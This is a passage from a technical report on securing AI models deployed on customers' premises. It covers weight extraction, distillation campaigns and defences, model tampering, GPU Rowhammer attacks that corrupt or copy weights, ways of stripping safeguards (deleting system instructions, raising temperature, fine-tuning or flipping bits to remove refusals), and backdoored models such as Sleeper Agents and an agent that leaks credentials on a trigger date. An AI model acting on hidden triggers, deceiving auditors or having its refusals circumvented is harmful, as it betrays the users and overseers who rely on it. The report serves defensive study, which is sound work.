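OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggested, among other remedies, refusing any request that combines a bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities while still allowing a bias doesn't prevent the attack, because an attacker can adjust the bias until a token just becomes the model's choice, and the size of that bias reveals the token's score. The most efficient version of this method took 3.7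 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query when the log-probabilities were visible.

Adding noise to the scores protects some of the information, but it can also make the answers worse. In Khilar's tests on a small artificial model, the error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise, but even noise about as large as the scores didn't conceal the hidden dimension.

The provider of a shipped model can simply leave both options out of the attested serving software, so that the recipient can't restore them.

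Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers. One reason may be that some weights there don't affect the answers. In one inner table of Khilar's artificial model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights could change without altering any answer, so no number of queries could determine them. That share is probably unrealistic, because the inputs to this model varied in only eight dimensions. A thief who only wants to reproduce the answers doesn't need such weights anyway.

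### Training a second model on the answers

Distillation avoids the problem of recovering weights. The thief sends the model (the teacher) many prompts, saves the answers and trains another model (the student) to give the same ones. Training lowers the sum

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gives that token after seeing everything before it. If the student gives the teacher's next word a probability of 10%, that word adds 2.3 to the sum. After training has raised the probability to 50%, it adds 0.7.

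The method needs only text, so the student can have a different architecture and vocabulary from the teacher. The student usually starts as a public model that already writes fluently, so it only has to learn from the answers what the teacher does better. AI companies also distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

Even a few thousand answers can be useful for training another model. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in 2024. After translation, these became 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights.

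Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the student then improves on tests of coding, hacking or biology, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report. Anthropic tested its defences by training models on real transcripts from its service. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that a student can improve significantly from fewer exchanges than Chinese companies had harvested. The company also found that a student can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking from exchanges that hardly mention either, because it learns to reason better in general. The teacher's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic gives no scores for these experiments.

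In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained a student model with seven billion weights on 10,000 answers from a teacher with 14 billion. The student then solved 67.8% of a set of competition mathematics problems and 91.5% of a set of programming tasks. These scores are useful as a baseline for testing defences, but they don't show how much the student learned, because it was already a capable model and none of the ten experiments tested it before training.

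A student can also improve after distillation through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on mathematics. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. Distillation made the student more likely to find a correct solution at least once in many attempts, which gave reinforcement learning more successes to strengthen. The answers a thief collects therefore don't have to produce a good copy on their own. The students that received both kinds of training had at most three billion weights, so the size of the effect in frontier models is unknown.

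### The campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

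By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic attributed these campaigns to five companies:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

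Some exchanges in the table were not new answers for a student model to imitate. Zhipu also used Claude to clean data it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude, and Moonshot showed the customers Claude's replies as if its own model had written them. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with these companies and supports US limits on chip exports to China.

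The US government made similar accusations that month. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy.

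The volume of traffic can't establish that causal claim. Some of the advisory's dates are also puzzling. It lists a dozen American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. One of them is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about seven months after R1. GPT-5 could therefore only have contributed to later versions.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique.

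The results from Javaheri and colleagues fit the view that distillation is one factor among several, since their student models improved a great deal with reinforcement learning and no teacher. But combining the two methods worked best, so distillation could still save a developer much time and money. Settling the question would require training a frontier model twice, with and without the American models' answers, and nobody outside these companies can do that.

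### A hosted service and a shipped copy

All these campaigns targeted services that the developers host themselves, where the attackers had to avoid detection. They bought access through resellers, paid with stolen cards and spread their requests over thousands of accounts. Anthropic describes a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which seemed harmless until variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

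Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs from the advisory that developers can look for, such as accounts that are active around the clock without the pauses of human users, and new subscriptions that reach their usage limits almost at once. A developer that detects a campaign can ban the accounts or require proof of identity.

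A recipient with its own copy of the model needs no false accounts. It can send prompts day and night, and the provider, which often can't see prompts on the customer's premises, may never know. Suppose one server generates 5,000 tokens a second across all the requests it is handling:

5,000 × 86,400 seconds = 432 million tokens a day

If the average answer is 1,000 tokens, that makes 432,000 answers a day. The server could match Xiaomi's 20-day total in less than a day and produce 10,000 answers, the number in Anthropic's threshold, in 33 minutes. Matching Alibaba's 151 million would take nearly a year, or about six weeks with eight servers. Transcripts of long coding tasks would take longer to generate because they can run to tens of thousands of tokens. A recipient that needs the server during working hours could still generate answers at night.

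*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) separates an attacker's query budget (how many times it can call the teacher) from its data budget (how many different prompts it has). On a hosted service, prices and account limits restrict the query budget. When the model is shipped, a recipient that has already paid for its server can make as many queries as the hardware allows, for little more than the cost of electricity. Its main constraint may then be finding enough useful prompts.

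The provider does have one advantage over a company that hosts its model, because it knows exactly who has the copy. If a hospital's supplier suspects distillation, it already has the customer's name, address and contract, whereas Anthropic had to trace networks of false identities.

### Changing the answers

Returning only labels, as Amulet does, or hiding a language model's scores makes each answer less informative and prevents theft of the final layer. This does little to prevent distillation of a language model, because distillation trains the copy on the text the model returns.

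Jiang tested nine ways of altering the text of the answers. In some, a second model paraphrased the answers, more or less freely, before the student was trained on them. With the strongest paraphrasing, the student scored 69.4% in mathematics, slightly more than with the original answers. Replacing 30% of the answers with wrong ones lowered the student's rating for conversation from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 but hardly affected its performance in mathematics or programming. Cutting answers off at 512 or 1,024 tokens also made little difference.

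Removing the reasoning from the model's answers was the only change with a large effect. It cut the student's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4%. The student's programming didn't suffer, since a program contains most of the reasoning needed to write it. But customers lose the reasoning too, and an engineer or doctor may need it to check the answer.

Several developers compromise by showing a summary of the model's reasoning. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic found that summaries and similar rewriting clearly reduced what a student model gained in coding and hacking, with mixed results in biology. Anthropic described these defences as "not yet highly robust". Javaheri and colleagues had a weak public model expand such summaries into plausible full reasoning, then trained student models on the result. After reinforcement learning, these students did about as well as those trained on the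 original reasoning. The researchers found this with one open model and with small versions of Claude and GPT.

The same study tested antidistillation sampling, which adjusts the teacher's choice of words to make its answers harder to learn from. The student performed worse at first, but reinforcement learning closed the gap at every setting except the highest, which reduced the teacher's performance by 86%. Even the mildest setting reduced it by 10%, probably too much for a paid product.

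On a hosted service, a developer can give worse answers only to users it suspects of copying the model. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers, and Help Net Security adds that developers can switch these users to a weaker model without telling them. A provider can't safely do this with a shipped model, because a program on the customer's server would have to decide, without human review, that the customer was copying the model. If the program were wrong, a hospital could get degraded answers without knowing it.

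Refusing to answer questions on a whole subject can work better. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to distil the hacking skills of Claude Fable, eventually gave up because of the model's safeguards, and then turned to an older Claude model and another company's model. The provider can ship a filter for this with the model, but it protects only subjects that the customer can do without. A bank that buys a model for programming will still receive programs, which could be used to train a copy.

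### Limits and meters inside the protected boundary

A provider can have the attested software limit the number of tokens the model generates.

A limit on queries is hard to enforce on a machine the recipient controls. If the counter starts from zero whenever the virtual machine restarts, the recipient can reset it by restarting the machine. If the software saves the count on disk, even encrypted, the recipient can restore an earlier copy of the disk. The recipient can also run several copies of the virtual machine, each with its own allowance. The provider can prevent all of this by using a counter in tamper-resistant hardware, or by having the key broker issue an allowance at each renewal and keep the total. An offline server can't reach the broker, so it would have to rely on local hardware, which the recipient can open.

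A daily allowance based on a customer's needs can prevent a copying campaign on Alibaba's scale, but not a small one aimed at a particular skill. Suppose a hospital has 500 staff who each need 20 answers a day of 1,000 tokens. That is 10 million tokens a day, or 2.3% of what the example server can produce. With that limit, collecting as many answers as Alibaba did would take 41 years, but collecting 10,000 would take one day's allowance, or a tenth of the allowance for ten days.

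The recipient may not need extra queries. The same hospital would accumulate 3.65 million exchanges in a year of ordinary work, more than Anthropic counted for Zhipu. It could save them and train a student model on them, and a meter would show nothing unusual. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts that intermediaries had saved from other people's use of Claude. Such everyday records would be a poor way to copy everything the model can do, but they would suit a hospital that wanted its own model for the same work so it could stop paying the provider.

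Javaheri and colleagues think the most promising defence is to look for patterns across many requests. They note that developers have mostly detected campaigns only in hindsight, partly because attackers use so many accounts. Detection would be easier in one respect inside a shipped server, because all the recipient's requests to that copy pass through it. But like an on-site misuse filter, a detector there couldn't compare requests across customers, and an offline recipient could test it without limit. It would also have to store some information about past prompts, which some customers would refuse to allow.

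### Licence terms and marks in the text

Distillation is not in itself illegal, as NDTV notes. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. A provider that ships a model can include the same rule in its contract, along with a right to inspect the customer's other models. But the provider first has to find out that distillation happened, and enforcing the contract would be difficult against a company in a country whose courts won't cooperate.

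Marks in the text might provide evidence of its source. Before each token, the serving software can use a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half and slightly favour one half. A reader won't notice. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 would come from the favoured halves, and 130 or more would do so by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 texts. If someone with the key counts 130, they can conclude that the text probably came from the marked model. As with marked weights, a separate key for each customer would show whose copy produced the text, and attested software would keep the marking switched on.

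Finding the mark in a text doesn't prove that anyone trained a model on it. Proof would require the pattern to survive training and appear in what the student writes. Jiang recommends watermarking as an alternative to altering answers, but he didn't test it. Javaheri and colleagues warn that rephrasing often breaks subtle patterns in text. Jiang's results suggest that a thief could rephrase the answers with little loss in the student's performance, because the student trained on heavily paraphrased answers did no worse in mathematics than the one trained on the originals.

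## Changing a model without reading it: bit flips, replaced files and altered settings

Someone can sabotage a model without reading its weights. Suppose a hospital has two encrypted models from the same provider, one for sorting emergency patients and one for billing. An intruder who swaps the two files learns nothing about the weights, but the emergency department now gets its advice from the billing model. This is a failure of integrity, because the department is no longer running the model the provider intended.

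Providers worried about theft mainly suspect the recipients, but recipients are often the victims when someone alters the model, because their own patients or customers get the wrong answers. An employee, an intruder or another user of the same machine may make the change. Recipients may also alter the model themselves, for example to stop it from refusing certain requests.

### DeepPayload and altered app models

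Phone apps provided an early example. In 2021, Li, Hua and colleagues presented DeepPayload, a tool that takes apart the model file in an app and adds a second, much smaller network beside the original. The small network looks for a trigger in each picture, such as a particular object. It produces a number g, which is close to 1 if the trigger is there and close to 0 if it isn't. A final step then combines two answers:

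y = (1 − g) × f(x) + g × t

Here f(x) is the original model's answer to the picture x, and t is the answer the attacker wants. On ordinary pictures g is about 0, so the app behaves as before. The attacker doesn't need to change the original weights or have any of the training data.

The trigger worked 93.5% of the time in the researchers' tests, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by no more than 1.4%. They found 54 apps on Google Play that were vulnerable to the attack. An attacker would still have to get the altered app onto someone's phone. Android won't install it as an update to the genuine app, because the developer's signature no longer matches, but a user might install it as a new app from another source.

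An app could check its model file before loading it, but an attacker who is already rewriting the app can delete that check as easily as a licence check.

### Why encryption needs an authentication tag

Ordinary encryption hides weights but doesn't always protect them from changes. In one common method, the cipher uses the key to produce a long string of random-looking bits k, and the program combines it with the weights w bit by bit:

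c = w ⊕ k

The operation ⊕ gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If an attacker flips one bit of the encrypted file c, decryption flips the same bit of the weight w. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or the weight.

One bit can matter a great deal. A 16-bit weight typically has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction m. If the weight is positive, its value is

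2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 has this effect:

| | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 01110 (14) | 0000000000 | 2^−1 = 0.5 |
| After | 0 | 11110 (30) | 0000000000 | 2^15 = 32,768 |

The model multiplies this weight by an input and adds the product to many others, and after the flip this product is far larger than the rest. Most trained weights lie between −1 and 1, so the same flip would make almost any of them 65,536 times larger. The attacker can easily find a suitable bit if the file has a readable header, as in the CryptoTensors format.

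Authenticated encryption detects the change. Zhu and colleagues give AES-GCM as an example of a cipher for their format. AES-GCM encrypts in the way just described, but its authentication tag reveals any change made by someone without the key.

But anyone with the master key, such as an employee, could decrypt a table, edit it and encrypt it again with valid tags. The digital signature is meant to catch this. The tags are in the header, which the provider signs with a private key that it never shares, so new tags make the signature invalid. The loading program must know the provider's public key in advance, because the header can also state where to find that key, and a forger could make it point to a different one.

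As Zhu and colleagues describe the format, it has no way to detect changes to tables that the provider left readable in a partly encrypted model. Only encrypted tables have tags, and the signature covers only the header. The provider could fix this by adding a hash of each readable table to the signed header.

All these checks depend on the loading program, which an administrator of an ordinary server can replace. With measured start-up and attestation, a replacement program doesn't get the key. The measurement covers the weights only if the software includes their hash in it.

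| Change | Authentication tag | Provider's signature | Measured start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone without the key edits the encrypted weights | Detects it | Still valid, because the header is unchanged | Detects it only if the measurement includes the weights |
| Someone with the key edits and re-encrypts the weights | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it only if the measurement includes the weights |
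| An administrator replaces the loading program | Misses it | Misses it if the new program ignores signatures | Detects it |
| An administrator restores an old, genuine version | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it only if the old version is off the approved list |
| A bit flips in memory after loading | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

### An old version with a valid signature

A signature proves who made a file, but not that the file is current. If an administrator restores an old release with a flawed filter, every tag and signature is still correct because the software is genuine. Security engineers call this a rollback attack.

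The signature in CryptoTensors covers the tags of all the encrypted tables together, so an attacker can't take a single layer from an old release and put it in a new one. But the complete old file still passes the signature check. The header has a version field, but it identifies the version of the file format, not the release of the model.

To prevent rollback to an older release, the provider can sign a release number along with the model, and the software can refuse any release below a minimum number. Like a limit on queries, that minimum must be protected by tamper-resistant hardware, or the administrator could reset it by restoring an old disk.

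The key broker can also block withdrawn releases by using a different master key for each release and withholding the keys for those releases. This fails if the recipient has saved an old key.

### GPUHammer and the first flipped weights

The checks on a file end once the model is in memory, where it may stay for months. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so they refresh every row of bits many times a second. Opening the same row repeatedly disturbs the charges in the rows beside it. If this happens often enough between two refreshes, it can flip a bit in those rows from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. Researchers have used this technique, called Rowhammer, against computers' main memory for more than a decade.

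*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes the first attack to flip bits in the memory of a discrete NVIDIA GPU, an RTX A6000 workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. To flip a bit, the attack had to open a row of memory at least 12,300 times between refreshes, which happen about every 23 milliseconds. A defence in the chips tracks up to 16 busy rows in each bank (a section of the chip) and refreshes their neighbours early. The attack overwhelmed this defence by opening more rows than it could track.

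The method produced eight bit flips in four memory banks, after about 30 hours on each bank. It produced none on a data-centre A100 GPU or a laptop's RTX 3080.

The attacker in this experiment shares the GPU with the victim, and their programs take turns running. The attacker finds a weak bit in its own memory and then frees that piece of memory. The memory manager allocates it to the next program that requests memory, which is the victim's. Some of the victim's weights are then stored on the weak bit, without the attacker ever reading them.

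Lin and colleagues tried four of the flips on five image models with 16-bit weights. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit and cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.3% to less than 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. The other four models did just as badly. These were the worst results from 50 attempts per model, but eight attempts were usually enough to cause such a drop. The other two flips hit the fraction, where they would turn 0.5 into about 0.5005 or 0.53, and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

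A model that gets everything wrong is easy to notice, so a subtler attacker would pick bits that change only one kind of behaviour. An earlier study, *PrisonBreak*, removed language models' refusals with at most 25 targeted bit flips. Choosing those bits presumably requires knowing the weights, so keeping the weights secret gives some protection against precise changes but none against crude damage.

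### GPUBreach: from one flipped bit to another user's weights

GPUHammer's attacker could damage weights by flipping bits, but could not read them. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of flip to gain access to everything in the GPU's memory.

A GPU gives each program its own set of addresses and page tables that translate them into physical locations. A program normally can't reach another program's data, because its page tables have no entry for that data. But the page tables are themselves in GPU memory. The attacker arranges for part of its own page table to be stored in memory that contains a weak bit, then flips that bit so that an entry points to the wrong place. In the researchers' example, the flip moved the location the entry pointed to by 16 megabytes. If the new location holds another part of the attacker's page table, the attacker can edit the table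 and add entries for any location on the card.

With error correction again off, the team found 34 flips in six banks of an RTX A6000, and nine of the flips suited this purpose. Finding a usable flip took about three hours on average. The attack then took over the memory in less than 20 seconds.

The researchers used this access to copy the weights of language models that another user was running on the same GPU. The models had about seven billion weights each and came from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma families. Copying one took about a minute and a half. The researchers then correctly identified the family of every model, including fine-tuned ones, by comparing simple statistics for each layer, such as the average weight and the share of zeros, with those of known models. They didn't try to run the copies, but the copied data contained the actual weights, and a thief who knows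 a model's family also knows its architecture.

The barrier between two users is stored as data in memory, and changing one bit of that data exposed the weights it protected. Keeping weights secret therefore depends on protecting that data from changes.

Lin and colleagues also found a less detectable way to sabotage a model, which leaves its weights intact. Programs on NVIDIA GPUs rely on the cuBLAS library for matrix multiplication, and its code is also in GPU memory. The researchers searched 5,436 branch instructions, the points at which a program can jump to a different step, for the one whose removal would do the most harm. Removing it reduced the accuracy of five image models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, and changed their running time by less than 7%. Regularly checking the weights against a stored hash would not have detected the change.

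The attack could also spread to the rest of the computer. Many servers have an IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory a device can reach. The Russian magazine Xakep reported in April that two similar attacks by other groups, GDDRHammer and GeForge, worked only with the IOMMU off. GPUBreach worked with it on, because the researchers corrupted messages that NVIDIA's driver accepts from the GPU without checking. This gave them full administrative rights on the host, which an ordinary user allowed to run GPU programs could gain in the same way.

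### GPUThor and the failure of error correction

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to make sure error-correcting code (ECC) was on, as TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported. On these cards, ECC stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to correct one flipped bit and to detect two. Three flips can look like a single flip elsewhere, and ECC then changes a fourth bit and reports the error as corrected. ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% in GPUHammer's tests, so some cloud companies leave it off.

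Error-correcting code (ECC) was sufficient while bit flips were rare, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) made them common. Earlier attacks spent most of their effort on decoy rows, which kept the chip's defence occupied. Repeating the important accesses didn't help, because the GPU merges repeated requests. *GPUThor* avoids this merging. The researchers also found that the chip's defence acts only about once in every 72 refresh intervals, which left them time to concentrate on the rows next to the target. They opened those rows 6.6 times as often as before.

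All three teams tested the RTX A6000:

| Attack | ECC | Result on the RTX A6000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | Off | 8 flips in four banks |
| GPUBreach | Off | 34 flips in six banks |
| GPUThor | Off | 57,247 flips in four banks |
| GPUThor | On | 94 errors that ECC couldn't correct and one that it miscorrected, in four banks |

With ECC off, GPUThor also flipped bits on the RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000, at rates from about 72,000 per gigabyte on the A4000 to 377,000 on the A5000.

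With ECC on, an attacker can crash the GPU about once an hour, because the GPU stops all programs when it finds an error it can't correct. Programs can keep using the corrupted data for about ten milliseconds before they stop. If the error is in a page table and the IOMMU is off, that is long enough to take control of the host. The single miscorrected error was more dangerous, because it caused no crash and let the researchers gain administrative rights even with the IOMMU on. Preparing such an attack took about four days, and carrying it out took less than two minutes.

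Lin and colleagues tested GPUThor with ECC enabled only on the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud company that didn't let them turn ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly says the attack gains these rights on all four cards with ECC enabled. Lin and colleagues also didn't repeat the earlier experiments on AI models. But they gained the same unrestricted access to GPU memory that GPUBreach used to copy weights, so ECC alone can't be relied on to protect one user's model from another user of these cards.

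The researchers reported the problem to NVIDIA in April 2026 and published in August, after NVIDIA had issued a security notice. OSG (2026), which connects research computing centres in the United States, warned its members that a driver update doesn't fully solve the problem. It told them to keep both ECC and the IOMMU on, and to deal first with machines that several people share.

### Data-centre GPUs and confidential mode

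None of these experiments flipped a bit on a GPU in confidential mode. The Toronto researchers succeeded only on NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. The large servers that run Gemini on customers' premises, or that follow NVIDIA's reference design, use newer GPUs with a different type of memory.

Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on several other cards, including three made for data centres (the A30, L4 and L40), and found no flips. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the cards are safe, because a different pattern of accesses might still flip bits in them. The number of known flips on the A6000 rose from eight to more than 57,000 in just over a year.

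Confidential mode should block the attack as GPUHammer carried it out. It gives an entire GPU to one confidential virtual machine, so a stranger's program can't occupy the memory next to the model. The GPUHammer paper makes this argument but didn't test it, and the GPUBreach paper lists the effect of confidential mode as unknown. An attacker would first have to run code inside the virtual machine, perhaps through a bug in the inference server. After that, only the memory's own defences would protect the weights, which are unencrypted in the GPU's memory.

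The simplest precaution is to let nobody else run programs on the model's GPU. Recipients that bought a server only for the model already do this, unlike those that put it on a workstation shared by a research group. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although GPUThor found that the card's counter largely stops after a few thousand. Regularly testing the model on fixed questions with known answers would reveal a loss of accuracy, but would probably miss a change that affected only a few unusual prompts.

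### Instructions, filters and settings around the weights

A model's behaviour also depends on the software around it, and this is easier to change than the weights. Whatever runs outside the protected virtual machine belongs in practice to the recipient, whose administrators can edit it like any other program. Attestation can cover whatever runs inside. The same safeguard can therefore be optional or compulsory depending on which side of this boundary it is on:

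| Part of the system | Outside the boundary, the recipient can | Inside the boundary, the provider can |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Rewrite or delete them | Fix some of the text and let the recipient add more |
| Input and output filters | Send prompts straight to the model | Make every request pass through them |
| Sampling settings | Choose any value | Set limits |
| Connected tools | Add tools and alter their results | Restrict which tools the model may call |
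| Fine-tuning | Submit any training examples | Screen examples and test the new weights before use |

System instructions are text that the software places before each conversation as part of the model's input, such as "Do not give doses for children." If the recipient's own software adds that sentence, an administrator can quickly remove it, and nothing in the remaining input will show the model that it was ever there.

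Sampling settings control how the software turns the model's scores into a choice of words. The most important is the temperature, T. The probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

where z is the score and the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose a model about to answer a dangerous request is choosing between "Sorry", with a score of 4, and "Sure", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it begins with "Sorry" 95% of the time. At a temperature of 3, this falls to 73%. Someone who asks ten times would get at least one "Sure" with a probability of 38% in the first case and 96% in the second. A high temperature also makes the rest of the answer less coherent, and the model may still refuse after a friendly start. But the recipient has weakened a safeguard without touching a weight.

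Tools are hard to bring inside the boundary. A hospital's model may look up test results in the hospital's own database, and the provider can't put that database in its virtual machine. Anyone who can alter the database, or the connection to it, can change the model's advice. The provider can restrict which tools the model calls and what it sends them, but can't guarantee that the results are true.

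Fine-tuning access lets the recipient change weights it can't read. The recipient submits examples, and the provider's software trains the model on them inside the boundary. The new weights stay secret, but examples that answer forbidden requests can teach the model to stop refusing them. The new weights also don't match any existing signature, so the protected software has to sign them or send them to the provider for approval before the model can start with them.

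An administrator may be able to disable a safeguard inside the virtual machine if the measurement leaves out the safeguard's settings. For example, a filter might read its list of banned subjects from a file when it starts. If the measurement includes the filter's program but not that file, an administrator can supply an empty list and the machine will still pass attestation. To prevent this, the provider can include the file in the measured image or have the program accept only a signed and current version. Recipients often have good reasons to change settings, so the provider has to decide which ones they may adjust and within what limits.

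The protection also ends when the answer leaves the virtual machine. A bank could edit the model's replies before its customers see them and still present them as the model's own. The protected software could sign each reply together with the prompt and settings, but customers would detect an edit only if their app checked the signature, and the bank usually supplies the app.

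## What the recipient cannot check: hidden behaviour and outside audits

A valid signature and a matching measurement show that a hospital is running the model its provider shipped, but not that the model is safe. The model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The provider may have planted it, or someone else may have added it through the training data without the provider noticing. A recipient that can't inspect the model's internals has to judge it by its answers.

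### What testing can establish

Testing works well for common faults. Suppose a hospital gives a model 3,000 cases drawn at random from its own records and finds no dangerous answers. If the model failed on one case in 1,000, the chance of such a clean result would be

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the ability to send queries as the minimum for any useful audit, because the answers are direct evidence of how the system behaves.

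But the calculation covers only cases like those in the sample, and a trigger can be something that no patient's record would contain, such as an arbitrary string of ten lower-case letters. There are about 141 trillion such strings, and a hospital that tried a million a day would need almost 400,000 years to try them all. A tester would not always need the exact trigger, but would still have to come close by luck. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that incomplete or corrupted versions of a trigger often work too, and that in some models a single token of it is enough.

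A trigger can also be an ordinary condition that hasn't been met yet, such as a date. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent that sends login credentials to an outsider when the system date is in 2026, while giving the same visible answer as on any other date. A hospital that tested the agent in 2025 would have found nothing unless it had changed the system date. It could still detect the theft by logging the agent's actions, or prevent it by blocking outgoing connections, and neither requires access to the weights. These precautions don't help if the harm is in the answer itself, such as a wrong dose.

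The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). One of its models behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop it. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial training sometimes made the model better at recognising its trigger and so at hiding the behaviour. A more specialised form of training has since removed backdoors more successfully without knowledge of the trigger, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), but it doesn't guarantee that none remain. A recipient also can't apply it to sealed weights.

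### The argument for deeper access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box audits, which use only inputs and outputs, from white-box audits, which can also examine and retrain the model. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. Testers have to guess which ones matter, and they miss failures that ordinary tests don't provoke, including backdoors.
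2. Black-box results can mislead. They depend on the testers' choice of questions, and a developer who knows the questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. A model's explanations of its own answers are also unreliable.
3. Access to the weights allows stronger tests. Auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, study the values inside the model, and retrain it to see whether a dangerous ability is dormant.
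4. Documents, training data and the developer's own test results help auditors decide where to look and trace a fault to its cause.
5. Developers can grant this access without letting the weights leave their control.

They conclude that audits meant to be rigorous need more than black-box access, even if customers will only ever query the model.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The third premise is strongest for image models, where a gradient shows how to change each pixel. Text consists of separate tokens that can't change by small amounts, so gradients are harder to use. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive.

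White-box access can also provide evidence that queries can't. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. Queries can produce examples in which it does or doesn't. Showing that nothing inside the model distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones would be much better evidence that its answers don't depend on their politics. However, nobody can yet analyse a large model thoroughly enough to rule out hidden behaviour in general.

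### Backdoors that full access does not reveal

Opening the model may not be enough to reveal hidden behaviour. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

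Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction works for any model. The company adds a component that treats part of each application as a digital signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's decision. Without the company's key, the bank can't feasibly produce a valid signature, so no practical amount of testing will find an application on which the altered model differs from the original. However, the construction doesn't try to hide the component, and a bank that could open the model might notice it. This result supports Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access.

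The second construction remains hidden even from a bank that has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network that decides by the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where x is the application. An honest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ at random and trains only the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest one draws the gᵢ so that multiplying any of them by a secret list of numbers s gives nearly a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an application then moves every cosine by half a turn and reverses its sign. A value of 0.81, for example, becomes −0.81. With every term reversed, the decision reverses too. To anyone without s, the gᵢ look like ordinary random numbers.

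The proof assumes, as some modern encryption does, that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are too hard for any efficient program to solve. A similar result for another simple network relies on a different hardness assumption. Both networks have one hidden layer with random weights, whereas developers of modern language models train all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether these hidden backdoors would survive further training.

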